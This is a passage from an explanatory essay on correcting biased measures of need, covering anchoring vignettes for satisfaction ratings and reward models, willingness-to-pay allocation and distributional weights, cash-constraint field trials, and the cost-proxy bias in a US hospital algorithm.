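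An engineer might try to remove leniency by subtracting each person's average rating from their scores. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) explains why this can fail. Some people who rated computer-generated images had much higher averages than others, but they had also seen different images, so they might have been more lenient or had better images to judge. The problem is worse for the clinics. If each patient has been to only one clinic and rated it once, their average is that rating, and subtracting it leaves zero for both clinics. To tell leniency from quality, the engineer needs everyone to rate something in common.

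### How many people call poor care good

Health researchers do this with vignettes, which are short descriptions of a fixed situation. For *Expectations of healthcare quality* (2019), Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues surveyed 17,996 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries. Everyone read about a man who visits a clinic for his blood pressure. The nurse is courteous and changes his medicine, but doesn't measure his blood pressure or ask about his symptoms. Fifty-three percent of respondents rated this care good, very good or excellent. Between 54 and 57 percent did so for versions in which the man had an injured arm, or in which the problem was poor communication and disrespect rather than missing checks.

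People with no formal schooling had 2.22 times the odds of university graduates of giving one of these high ratings. If half of the graduates gave one, 69 percent of people without schooling would. Past discrimination by health staff raised the odds by 47 percent. The largest difference was by health: people in excellent health had five times the odds of people in poor health. Healthy people need less from a clinic and may be more cheerful about everything, so a high rating isn't always a sign of deprivation.

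Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries*, found a much lower figure than the 2019 study. Of 18,312 adults who had used health care in the previous year, 16.1 percent rated a poor visit fair or better. The 2019 study didn't count "fair" as a high rating. By its cut-off, the 2026 figure is about 8 percent, so the gap between the studies is larger than the 16.1 percent figure suggests.

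Adding richer countries explains only some of the gap. India was in both studies and had one of the highest rates in 2026, but only 31.2 percent of people there rated the poor visit fair or better. Lewis and colleagues attribute the difference to their vignette, their nationally representative samples, and their inclusion of people with less schooling and income. But including these people should have raised the figure, because both studies found that people with less schooling were more likely to rate poor care highly.

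The vignette is a better explanation. Lewis and colleagues wrote theirs to be unambiguously bad, while the nurse in the 2019 vignette was polite and did something. Careless answers may also have contributed. The 2019 survey recruited people who had typed a web address that no longer existed or never had, and someone clicking at random on one of its five answers would choose good or better 60 percent of the time. The researchers kept the survey short and varied the order of the answers to discourage this. A description of good care could have revealed people who rated everything alike, but they didn't include one. Still, the answers differed by schooling, so they weren't purely random. In real visits, nurses are often polite but skip a check, so the 2026 figure could understate how often patients accept poor care.

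### What poverty does not explain

Within countries, the 2026 results fit the idea that having less lowers people's standards, but the effect is modest. Compared with the lowest-income third, the highest-income third had 32 percent lower odds of rating the poor visit fair or better. If 18 percent of the poorest third gave that rating, for example, about 13 percent of the richest third would. People who had waited an hour or more at their last visit had 25 percent higher odds of giving it than people who hadn't.

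The differences between countries are much larger and don't follow wealth. The share of people who rated the poor visit fair or better ranged from 6.3 percent in the United Kingdom to 41.1 percent in South Korea. Across the 18 countries, this share had almost no correlation with health spending per person (−0.15), though leaving out South Korea and the United States strengthened the correlation to −0.53. Lewis and colleagues suggest that quick visits centred on medication may suit what many South Koreans want. If so, those patients have a different idea of good care rather than a lower standard.

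Many people were also harder to please than the researchers expected. When respondents read about an adequate visit, 64.4 percent rated it below "very good", ranging from 40.1 percent in Nigeria to 85 percent in Italy. Neither income nor schooling made a clear difference. The high share is partly due to the cut-off. The researchers counted "good" as too low, reasoning that people often use it as a neutral default. If they had accepted "good", about 30 percent of respondents would have underrated the visit. The vignette also didn't mention a prescription, which many patients see as the sign of a successful visit.

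Only 5.7 percent of respondents were easy to please, rating both visits highly. Another 10.5 percent rated the poor visit fair or better but the adequate one below very good. So about two-thirds of the people the study classes as having low expectations also had high expectations by its other measure. Some of them may have seen little difference between the two visits or judged them by a detail such as the prescription.

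Roder-DeWan and colleagues suspect a cycle in which poor care lowers expectations, which then reduces the pressure to improve care. Their evidence is a link between past discrimination and low expectations, but the 2026 study found no clear link. Both studies questioned each person only once, so neither can show whether bad experiences came before low standards.

### Correcting a rating with vignettes

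The problem also arises outside clinics. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example of Sen's about self-reported illness in India. Kerala has the country's longest life expectancy but also its highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with woeful medical facilities, has one of the lowest rates. King and colleagues propose asking people to rate their own situation and then, on the same scale, the situations of several fictional people, described in anchoring vignettes. Since everyone rates the same fictional situations, any systematic difference in the ratings must come from how people use the scale.

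The simplest correction replaces each person's rating of their own visit with its position among their vignette ratings. Suppose the cleaner and an accountant each rate their last clinic visit from 1 to 5, then rate two vignettes, one describing a poor visit in which the nurse skips the blood pressure check and one describing an adequate visit with a proper examination and follow-up. With two vignettes, there are five possible positions: worse than the poor visit (1), the same as it (2), between the two (3), the same as the adequate visit (4), and better than it (5).

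| Rater | Own visit | Poor vignette | Adequate vignette | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 (same as the poor visit) |
| Accountant | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 (between the two) |

The cleaner's raw score is higher, but the visit she described was no better than the poor one, while the accountant's was better. The corrected positions give only the order of the two visits, not how much better the accountant's was.

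The method also loses information when someone gives the same score to everything. If the cleaner had given 5 to her own visit and to both vignettes, her visit could be anywhere from position 2 to position 4. *Anchoring Vignettes*, an online guide, likewise treats answers as ties when someone ranks the vignettes in an inconsistent order. King and colleagues usually use five to seven vignettes, which allow finer distinctions but take longer to answer. Asking the cleaner directly whether her visit was better or worse than the one in the story would be quicker, but in the survey experiments in *Improving Anchoring Vignettes*, direct comparisons produced less consistent and less informative answers than separate ratings.

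Geldsetzer, Haakenstad and colleagues (2018), in *Non-technical health care quality and health system responsiveness in middle-income countries*, applied the simple correction to ratings by 23,749 patients, most aged 50 or over, in six countries. Patients rated seven aspects of their last visit, such as waiting time and respect, and one vignette for each aspect. In the raw ratings, 4.3 percent of patients in China and 23.8 percent in Ghana rated at least one aspect bad or very bad. The correction instead counts patients who rated at least one aspect below its vignette, which raises the figures to 17.4 and 50.8 percent. These increases depend partly on how good the care in the vignettes was, so they don't measure how much low expectations had inflated the ratings.

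Comparisons between groups are more informative, because the vignettes were the same for all patients. Rural patients were no more likely than urban patients to report a bad visit by raw ratings, but 22 percent more likely after correction. Also after correction, patients with a college education were 28 percent less likely than patients with no schooling to have had a bad visit, a difference the raw ratings didn't clearly show. We would expect this pattern if people used to worse care had been rating it generously.

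Geldsetzer and colleagues keep both the raw and the corrected ratings. The World Health Organization wants health systems to meet people's legitimate expectations, and the researchers regard the raw rating as the better measure of that. They regard the corrected rating as the better measure of the care itself. The town faces the same choice. If its recommender is supposed to leave people content, the cleaner's four stars are accurate without correction.

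A statistical version of the method uses the vignette ratings to estimate where on the quality scale each kind of person starts to use each rating. One person might call care "good" once it passes 3 out of 10, and another only once it passes 6. These thresholds can vary with income, schooling, age and sex. Not everyone has to rate every vignette, so surveys can be shorter.

Rice, Robone and Smith (2008), in *The measurement and comparison of health system responsiveness*, tried this version on surveys from Mexico, India and the Philippines. People's use of the rating scale varied with income and schooling, and less with age and sex, but not always as the poverty account predicts. In India, better-educated people judged more harshly whether staff treated patients with dignity, but richer people were more lenient. In Mexico, people with more money or schooling used both ends of the scale more.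 In the study's preliminary results, the correction mostly shrank richer patients' apparent advantage, whereas the poverty account predicts that it would grow.

### When the two assumptions fail

King and colleagues state two assumptions behind the correction. The first, response consistency, is that each person uses the scale the same way for themselves as for the people in the vignettes. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the situation in a vignette the same way, apart from random error. The table shows four patients' ratings of their own visits and of the poor vignette.

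| Patient | Her own visit | Own rating | Poor vignette | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts little for anyone | As bad as the vignette | 4 | 4 | Same as the poor visit, which is right |
| Accepts little only for herself | As bad as the vignette | 4 | 1 | Better than the poor visit, which is wrong |
| Is polite about her own nurse | As bad as the vignette | 4 | 1 | Better than the poor visit, which is wrong |
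| Judges a visit by its prescription | Thorough, with no prescription | 3 | 4 | Worse than the poor visit, which is wrong |

The correction works properly only for the first patient. The second violates response consistency, and her case matters most for deprivation, because someone who has learned that she isn't entitled to much may still be indignant on behalf of a stranger. King and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which people who feel inferior to the characters in the vignettes demand more before saying that they themselves have a lot of influence over the government. The fourth patient violates vignette equivalence, because she sees a different level of quality in the story than other readers do. To avoid this, Roder-DeWan and colleagues stated in their vignettes which checks the nurse had skipped.

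Researchers can partly check the assumptions when they have an independent measure. In one comparison, people in Slovakia saw better than people in China on an eye chart but rated their own sight worse. Correcting the ratings with vignettes put the two countries in the same order as the chart. Dignity has no comparable independent measure, and Geldsetzer and colleagues say that they couldn't verify either assumption in their data, although earlier surveys gave some support to vignette equivalence.

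The town could test the method on its clinics by sending actors trained to pose as patients. Roder-DeWan and colleagues cite an Indian study that used such actors and found that only 21 percent of providers managed tuberculosis correctly. If the corrected ratings ranked the clinics in the same order as the actors' reports, the town would have some reason to trust the corrected ratings.

### Courtesy and fear of losing a service

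The third patient in the table has ordinary standards and knows that her visit was bad, but she gives it four stars because she likes the nurse or because complaining seems rude. Survey researchers call this courtesy bias. Fear can have the same effect when there is only one clinic and a patient worries that she could lose its help if she criticizes it. Correcting for expectations won't remove either effect, because neither comes from what she expected. The correction can even hide the problem, since her frank rating of the fictional nurse makes her own nurse look good by comparison.

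*Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8* (McGrath, El-Vecih and colleagues, 2026) analyses ratings by 337 people who used mental health and support services in North-West Syria during the war. The average score was 27.5 out of 32. Interviewers had told participants that neither their counsellor nor the service would learn that they had taken part, but the researchers think that fear of damaging relationships or losing care, and a history of authoritarian rule, may still have discouraged criticism. They had no way to measure how much.

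The clearest evidence is that 45 of the 46 least satisfied participants said they would come back. Many valued a counsellor who listened and treated them with respect, even though their main problem remained. Others had nowhere else to go, and one man with obsessive–compulsive disorder said, "I don't have any other option." Answers about recommending the service to a friend were distorted in the other direction. Of the 41 people who wouldn't recommend it, 34 gave the stigma of mental illness as their reason, and 32 of those were women.

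Meta's researchers preferred hearts to other reactions as a training signal partly because hearts were associated with a higher chance that a new user would still be active in the second week. But a user who can't afford a lawyer or a doctor may keep returning to a chatbot regardless of its quality, so her return is weak evidence that its answers were good.

Asking about facts avoids some of these problems. Low expectations are unlikely to affect a patient's answer to "Did anyone take your blood pressure?", and a polite patient can answer it without criticising anybody. King and colleagues warn that concrete questions about broad concepts tend to be more reliable but not more valid. For example, a clinic could take everyone's blood pressure and still treat them with contempt, which this question would miss.

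### Putting the correction into a reward model

A developer could build vignettes into the training of a reward model. Some of the chatbot's users would rate two fixed answers to the same question, say one that explains correctly how to apply for a childcare place and one that gives last year's deadline. They would also rate the answers to their own questions on the same scale. The model would then give each answer a score r that is the same for everyone, and give each person a threshold c(j) for awarding at least j stars:

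P(at least j stars) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − c(j))))

A cleaner with a low threshold will rate more generously than an accountant with a high one, even when the answers are equally good, as happened when raters could reject every answer. The two ask different questions and never rate the same reply, so a model without personal thresholds would treat the gap in their ratings as a difference between the answers. Because both also rate the two fixed answers, the model can attribute the gap to the raters. Pairwise votes cancel this kind of leniency without any vignettes, but a single heart or star rating doesn't.

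No published reward model appears to use vignettes rated by its own users, though some recent work comes close. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels of absolute quality to the training data, but they come from another reward model and two AI judges, so they contain no information about how any particular user rates things. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) had people explain their ratings in writing and had GPT-4 turn each rating and explanation into a score from 0 to 100 under a common set of rules. The new scores aligned well with experts' scores. This method could help correct the cleaner's rating if she writes that the answer never told her how to apply, but not if she writes only that it was kind.

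Raters also have to be able to tell which fixed answer is better. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tested this by having AI judges rate right and wrong answers on a five-point scale. The right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. When the judges were shown the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. People who have never heard of the childcare scheme would probably also struggle to tell the answers apart, so the developer should tell them which deadline is out of date.

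Vignettes suit chatbots better than video feeds because King and colleagues' method requires what it measures to mean the same thing to everyone. An answer about a deadline is right or wrong for everyone, but the same comedy clip may be better for one viewer than for another. Different ratings of the same clip on Kuaishou would therefore reflect both taste and leniency.

Few users will answer extra questions, since fewer than 2 percent click on even one. The developer might therefore ask a small sample to rate the vignettes and apply the average thresholds for each income or education group to everybody else. This takes little effort, but it would discount praise from poor people in general, including those with high standards. In the 2026 health study, 83.9 percent of all respondents recognised the poor visit as poor, and the gap between income groups was small compared with the variation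 within them. The adjustment would lower a five-star rating from a cleaner with high standards who had found a good clinic, because other cleaners tend to accept worse care.

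## Allocating goods by willingness to pay

People give up nothing by adding stars to a rating, which is one reason politeness and low expectations can inflate ratings. The town could instead use willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up for something. A system can estimate it from auction bids or from the prices people accept and refuse. Exaggerating is risky because a winning bidder may have to pay what she offered. But a bid depends both on how much someone wants a thing and on what else they would have to go without, which is why the applicant with 30 a month to spare lost out on the bookkeeping course.

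### How wealth gets into a bid

Suppose a water filter would raise a household's wellbeing by g. Its highest bid, b, is the payment that would hurt exactly as much as the filter would help. For a small gain, the harm from paying is about b times the worth of one extra unit of money, written μ, so:

b ≈ g / μ

An extra unit of money is generally worth less to people as they get richer. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, in which a household with income y gets wellbeing of ln(y) from money. An extra unit is then worth 1/y, so the household bids roughly gy for a good that adds g to its wellbeing. The exact bid, b, solves ln(y) = ln(y − b) + g, which gives b = y(1 − e^(−g)).

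| | Poorer household | Richer household |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Gain in wellbeing from the filter | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Worth of an extra unit of money | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| Rough bid | 200 | 1,000 |
| Exact highest bid | 181 | 975 |
| Least it would accept to give up a filter it owned | 221 | 1,025 |

An auction would send the filter to the richer household, where it does a quarter as much good. Asking owners for a selling price doesn't solve the problem, as the last row shows. Owners don't need cash to name a selling price, but the richer household still asks for more because an extra unit of money matters less to it.

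A learner can't work out how much each household would gain from the bids alone. A household with an income of 1,000 and a gain of 0.20 would bid 181, but so would a household with an income of 4,000 and a gain of only 0.046. To distinguish them, the learner needs their incomes and an assumption about how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. It also has to assume that a gain of 0.20 represents the same improvement in wellbeing for both households. No choice could test that assumption, because multiplying all of one household's wellbeing figures by ten would leave its bids unchanged.

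### Selling first and redistributing afterwards

Many economists still argue that markets should allocate goods to whoever will pay most, and that the government should deal with poverty through taxes and cash payments. The filter example shows why this is a serious argument. Suppose the town already owns a filter and has four ways to allocate it.

| What the town does | Poorer household's change in wellbeing | Richer household's change in wellbeing |
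|---|---|---|
| Sells it to the richer household for 500 and keeps the money | 0 | +0.025 |
| Sells it to the richer household for 500 and gives the money to the poorer one | +0.405 | +0.025 |
| Gives it to the poorer household | +0.20 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for it | +0.10 on average | +0.025 on average |

Both households are better off in the second row than in the third. The poorer household would rather have 500 than a filter it values at 181, so it is worse off if the town insists on giving it the filter instead.

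But the argument holds only if the money reaches poor people. A company that runs an auction keeps the proceeds, and a water department may have no power to pay benefits. Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, adds that the theorem behind the advice breaks down when the government lacks information about people. The town can't always see who is poor, and if it offers 500 to anyone who claims to be, many people who aren't poor will claim it too. The advice also assumes that a bid reflects the full benefit, but a bid for clean water may leave out the benefit to neighbours who would otherwise catch an infection.

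### Weighting the bids

If people won't receive the cash, an analyst can adjust their bids instead. A distributional weight sets how much a unit of money counts when a particular group gains or loses it. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) defends weights as a way to make a recorded dollar represent the same amount of wellbeing whoever receives it.

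In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, let agencies use such weights when they compare a rule's costs and benefits. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) observes that the traditional method has weights too, since it counts a dollar equally for everyone. It suggests this formula:

weight = (group's median income / national median income)^(−1.4)

The exponent of 1.4 is OMB's estimate of how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. Logarithmic utility corresponds to an exponent of 1. If the median income in the filter example is 5,000, the poorer household's weight is 9.5 and the richer one's is 0.14. Their weighted bids are about 1,725 and 140, so the filter goes to the poorer household.

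Weights can also overcorrect. Suppose the filter would raise the poorer household's wellbeing by only 0.02, because its tap water is already fairly clean. It would bid 20, and its weighted bid of 188 would still beat the richer household's 140. With an exponent of 1, the weighted bids would be 99 and 244, and the filter would go to the richer household, which would gain more from it. An analyst who doesn't know the exponent therefore can't tell which household should get the filter when the gains are close.

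Agencies didn't have to use weights. Those that did could treat the weighted figure as their main estimate, but they also had to publish the traditional estimate and apply the same weights to costs and benefits. Weighting the costs matters because poorer customers may pay for a rule through higher prices.

The option didn't last long. The new guidance applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). At the end of that month, *Executive Order 14192* (White House, 2025) directed OMB to revoke the guidance and restore the 2003 version. The White House lists the memo that did so under 12 February 2025.

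*Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function Is Not Society's Social Welfare Function* warns that weighting property losses by income could be very inefficient. Under OMB's formula, a dollar counts as $2.64 for households on half the median income and $0.38 for households on twice the median. A rule that cost the richer households $6 for every $1 it saved the poorer ones would therefore pass a cost-benefit test, though both groups would be better off if the richer households gave the poorer ones $2 instead.

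The same critique includes an objection to weighting protection from fatal accidents. Suppose willingness to pay for safety is proportional to income. Households with half the median income would pay half as much as the median household for the same protection, but after weighting, their safety would count 1.32 times as much as the median household's. The safety of households with twice the median income would count 0.76 times as much. OMB warned analysts that population averages often include a weighting already, so weighting them again would be inconsistent.

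Blomquist, in *Advice on guidance peer review of draft Circular A-4 regulatory analysis*, wanted the main estimate to use ordinary market values, with effects on particular groups shown alongside it, so that officials could see how much efficiency they were giving up to help a group. However, a recommender system or an auction can't leave that trade-off to an official each time. Whoever builds it has to choose in advance how much weight to give each person's willingness to pay, and leaving the weights out gives everyone a weight of 1.

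### Rationing when nobody can check incomes

Dworczak studies what a planner should do without seeing anyone's income. Each person in the model has a willingness to pay and a welfare weight, which is the value to society of giving that person one more unit of money. The planner knows how the two are related across the population but doesn't know each person's weight. Asking people doesn't help, since they would report whatever got them a better deal. But if the people who bid low tend to be poor, the planner can learn something from the bids about who needs help.

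The result depends on how strong that relationship is. In Dworczak's simplest case, willingness to pay is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and the planner returns all revenue as an equal payment to everyone. A single price is then best if the average weight at every level of willingness to pay is no more than twice the overall average, but it usually shouldn't be the market price. The planner should tax the good if buyers have below-average weights and subsidise it if they have above-average ones.

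For example, suppose willingness to pay for a filter is spread evenly from 0 to 1,000, each filter costs 300 to make, and the average weight falls in a straight line from 1.5 among people who would pay nothing to 0.5 among those who would pay 1,000. Dworczak's formula gives a price of 422. About 58 percent of people buy, and the tax of 122 funds a payment of about 70 to everyone. Someone willing to pay 350 no longer buys a filter, but she receives about 70 instead of the 50 she would have gained by buying at 300.

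Once some group's average weight exceeds 2, it can be best to add a cheaper option that only some of the people who ask for it will get. Suppose the town sells a filter for 500, or offers a 50% chance to buy one for 100. The richer household, which would pay up to 975, gains 475 from the certain option and an expected 437.50 from the chance, so it pays 500. The poorer household would never pay 500, but it takes the chance. Their choices separate the two households without either having to declare its income. If the cheap filters were free, the richer household's expected gain from the chance would rise to 487.50, and it would choose the chance too.

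The rationed option gives some filters to people who want them less, so it is worth having only where inequality is large. The share of people who are poor also matters. If four-fifths of the town were like the poorer household, that household's weight would be only 1.2 times the average, and an equal payment to everyone would reach mostly poor people. If only one-fifth were like it, its weight would be 4.2 times the average and the payment would mostly go to others. Dworczak adds that rationing is a mistake when bids differ mainly because tastes differ. The case for rationing is probably strongest for expensive necessities such as housing and health care.

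*Redistribution Through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) extends the analysis to markets with unequal buyers and sellers. If the sellers are mostly poorer than the buyers, the best design charges buyers more than sellers receive and shares the difference among the sellers. If inequality is large among the buyers or among the sellers, price controls may be best even though they cause shortages.

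These designs assume that the planner controls the whole market. *Optimal In-Kind Redistribution* (2024) and *Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) instead let people buy privately. If a shop sells the same filter for 400, the richer household won't pay the town 500, and the town loses the money it would have used to help others.

### When people want something but lack the cash

In the formula, a household can spend its income whenever it likes. Real households often have to pay today for something that saves them money later, and field experiments can test whether having to pay upfront lowers their bids.

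Berkouwer and Dean (2022), in *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies*, enrolled 1,018 people who cooked on traditional charcoal stoves in informal settlements around Nairobi. A better-insulated stove cost $40 in the shops and cut charcoal spending by 39 percent, which saved a household about $237 over two years. To measure willingness to pay, the researchers sealed a random price between 1 cent and $29.99 in an envelope for each person. A field officer asked about a series of prices until she found the most the person would pay, then opened the envelope. If the sealed price was no higher than that amount, the person bought the stove at the sealed price. Nobody could lower the price by understating what they would pay.

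The average limit was $12. Among people randomly chosen to be offered a three-month loan, it was $25. Another random group received text messages about their charcoal spending for a month, worked out what they would save over a year, and planned how to use the money. This had no effect on their limits. Ignorance of the stove is also an unlikely explanation, because over 98 percent had heard of it. When the researchers asked 153 people in a pilot why they hadn't bought one, the answers were overwhelmingly about affordability.

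Credit alone probably accounts for less than the full jump to $25. The jump was $4 smaller among people whom the researchers reminded about the repayments. About 13 percent of those who bought on credit had repaid less than a tenth of what they owed by the end, and some people may have offered more because they would lose only the stove if they defaulted. Even with a loan, the average offer was well below the shop price. Berkouwer and Dean point out that it matched what the stove would save over the loan's three months.

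Their next trial suggests that a high price can exclude the people with the most to gain. In late 2025, Berkouwer and Dean (2026), in *Subsidise the stove, not the electricity*, offered electric stoves to about 2,000 charcoal-using households in Nakuru County, Kenya. Cutting the $82 price by three-quarters raised the share who bought one from about one in ten to about half. Subsidising the stove's electricity made no detectable difference, and each dollar of that subsidy added only about 1 cent to what people would pay for the stove. Many of those who bought only at the lower price were heavy charcoal users who had been unable to cover the upfront cost. As a result, each tonne of avoided carbon emissions cost $13 in subsidy when households couldn't borrow and $22 when they could.

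Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, found a similar result for bed nets at far lower prices. Of the 20 prenatal clinics they studied in Kenya, four served as a control group, and the other 16 each offered pregnant women insecticide-treated nets at one of four prices, from nothing to 60 cents. Uptake was 60 percentage points lower at 60 cents than when the nets were free.

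Supporters of charging argue that a price keeps nets away from people who don't need them or won't use them. Cohen and Dupas tested both claims. Women who paid were no more anaemic than the average patient, and anaemia is a common sign of malaria. In home visits a few months later, women with free nets were no less likely to be using them than women who had paid, but this comparison is imprecise because so few women had bought nets at the higher prices. Cohen and Dupas infer that the women had trouble borrowing or saving, though they didn't offer loans, so the inference is less direct than in the stove trial. The women's choices also left out the protection that widespread use of nets gives to neighbours who have none.

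### When the low bid is about the product

Evidence on clean water is more mixed. *Spring Cleaning* (Kremer, Leino and colleagues, 2011) studied a programme in rural Kenya that protected natural springs, in random order, from contamination. The programme cut faecal contamination at the springs by 66 percent and child diarrhoea by a quarter. The study then estimated what people would pay for cleaner water from how much further they walked to get it. J-PAL, a research network that summarises such trials, reports the result as $0.89 per case of diarrhoea avoided and $2,715 per child's death avoided, which was about a third of what households said they would pay and less than a tenth of the value policymakers often use.

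The low figures do not mean that these parents cared little about their children's lives. Researchers convert walking time into money at the value of local people's time, so a poor woman's extra hour of walking becomes a small sum however much she wants the water. Kremer and colleagues consider the low figures consistent with models in which the demand for health rises steeply with income. But the low valuation may be partly accurate, because water became contaminated again on the way home or in storage, and so protecting a spring improved the water people drank by less than 66 percent.

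A newer trial found that people would pay much more for a better product. For *The Value of Clean Water*, Burlig, Jina and Sudarshan (2026) worked with a company that treats water locally and delivers it to homes in rural Odisha, India. Across about 60,000 households, they compared varied prices, a free ration, and an entitlement that households could exchange. At low prices, more than 90 percent of households took the water, and they kept taking it throughout the experiment. Willingness to pay was several times higher than earlier indirect estimates. The amount people would accept to go without the water was higher still, and it exceeded the cost of supplying more.

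The American Economic Association's *Delivering clean water* (2026) notes that few people use chlorine tablets to make their water safe, even when the tablets are free. Lack of cash can't explain why people refuse free tablets. Burlig and colleagues suggest that the aftertaste and inconvenience put people off. An analyst who saw low bids for both nets and tablets might subsidise both, but improving the tablets' taste matters more than lowering their price.

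The town could run the same kind of test before drawing conclusions from low bids for its filters. It could let one random group pay in instalments, explain the health benefits to another, and give a third free filters, then check a few months later whether the third group was using them. If instalments raise the bids, people were short of cash. If the free filters go unused, the low bids were probably a fair guide to how little people wanted them. None of these tests measures the effect of wealth itself, because paying in instalments changes when a poor household pays without making it any richer.

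### Pricing systems that learn from purchases

A learned pricing system can have the same problem even if it uses no data on income. Suppose 80 households in the town are like the poorer one in the filter example and 20 are like the richer one, and each filter costs the seller 50. The system tries various prices, records who buys, and chooses the most profitable price. At 181 it sells 100 filters for a profit of 13,100. At 975 it sells 20 for a profit of 18,500. It therefore charges 975, and the 80 poorer households, which would gain most from a filter, go without.

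If the system can tell the groups apart, perhaps by address, it can charge the poorer households 181 and the others 975, and make 28,980. Everyone then gets a filter. But 181 is the most the poorer households are willing to pay, so paying it lowers their wellbeing as much as the filter raises it, and they end up no better off.

Recent research on such systems is mostly theoretical. Augias, Ghersengorin and Barreto's *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024, revised May 2026) studies how to divide a monopolist's customers into groups to help the poor. Under the best division, the seller charges richer people more and may earn extra profit at the expense of buyers' total gains. The paper shows that a regulator could achieve this division with price rules. Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats prices and purchases as only partial signals of benefit in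 an economy with very capable AI, but deliberately offers no formula that a pricing system could use.

In the town's case, it would be simpler and more helpful than using weights if the operator told the system to maximise buyers' gains while covering its costs. The system would then charge 50, and all 100 households would buy. Weights matter when there aren't enough filters, or places on a course, for everyone who would pay the cost.

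### Finding out who is poor

The weights depend on income data, which people have a reason to misreport. If the richer household in the auction claims an income of 1,000, it gets the same weight as the poorer one and wins again with its bid of 975. Estimating income from spending would introduce other errors.

Using group averages avoids having to ask individuals, but it blurs the differences that the weights are meant to capture. OMB warned that if a rule affects only the poorest tenth of people, an analysis by income quarters will understate its effect. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2025) discuss the modelling and data problems, and recommend that agencies work with the National Science Foundation on example analyses for others to follow. Berkouwer and Dean similarly conclude that, for stoves, finding the households most short of credit is harder than giving everyone a discount.

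Checking documents would stop some misreporting, but it could also exclude the people the weights are meant to help. The cleaner's employer pays her in cash, so she has no payslip to prove her low income. A system that gave extra weight only to documented poverty would give her bid none. The town could still let her pay in instalments, or offer her an even chance of getting the cheaper filter, without asking what she earns.

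## Using spending, complaints and usage as measures of need

Records that public services already keep seem to avoid these problems, because the cleaner doesn't have to bid, rate anything or prove her income. The town can look up what clinics spent on her, which faults she reported and which buses she took. When a system predicts such a record instead of the need behind it, the record is called a proxy label. Spending may stand in for illness, complaints for broken streets, and bus trips for the wish to travel.

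A need leaves a record only if the person can get the service. Suppose a town's nurses can make 100 home visits to people with high blood pressure, shared between two districts of 1,000 adults each.

| Measure | Station Road | Hillside | Visits Hillside gets if the town allocates by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with high blood pressure | 300 | 300 | 50 |
| Adults with a diagnosis | 240 | 150 | 38 |
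| Yearly spending on their treatment | 120,000 | 45,000 | 27 |

A model trained on past spending would send 73 of the visits to Station Road, although the districts are equally ill. Its spending forecasts would be accurate, since Hillside's patients will probably get less treatment next year too, so testing only those forecasts would not reveal the problem.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

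The best-known case of this error comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The study's data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

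The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the year from their age, sex and previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The researchers had both its predictions and the patients' medical records, so they could compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score were.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

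Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would still have ranked Black patients too low. As Kusner and Loftus (2020) write in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, "treatment that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper".

Everyone in the data had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on two kinds of cause. Poorer patients may lack transport, time off or childcare, or may not know when to seek care. Race can also reduce care directly, through discrimination, doctors' assumptions and patients' justified distrust. The study doesn't measure how much each cause contributed. Black patients did have lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests they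 were treated late.

### How much a different label changed

The researchers first simulated a corrected rule. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

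That figure relies on illnesses that patients turned out to have, which an algorithm in use has to predict. A second experiment better shows what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
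|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but that group accounted for less of the hospital's spending. A hospital that runs the programme to save money would therefore give up something by switching. The researchers consider the manufacturer's choice of cost reasonable on its face, partly because the programme did aim to reduce costs, and note that non-profit hospitals and government agencies used the same label.

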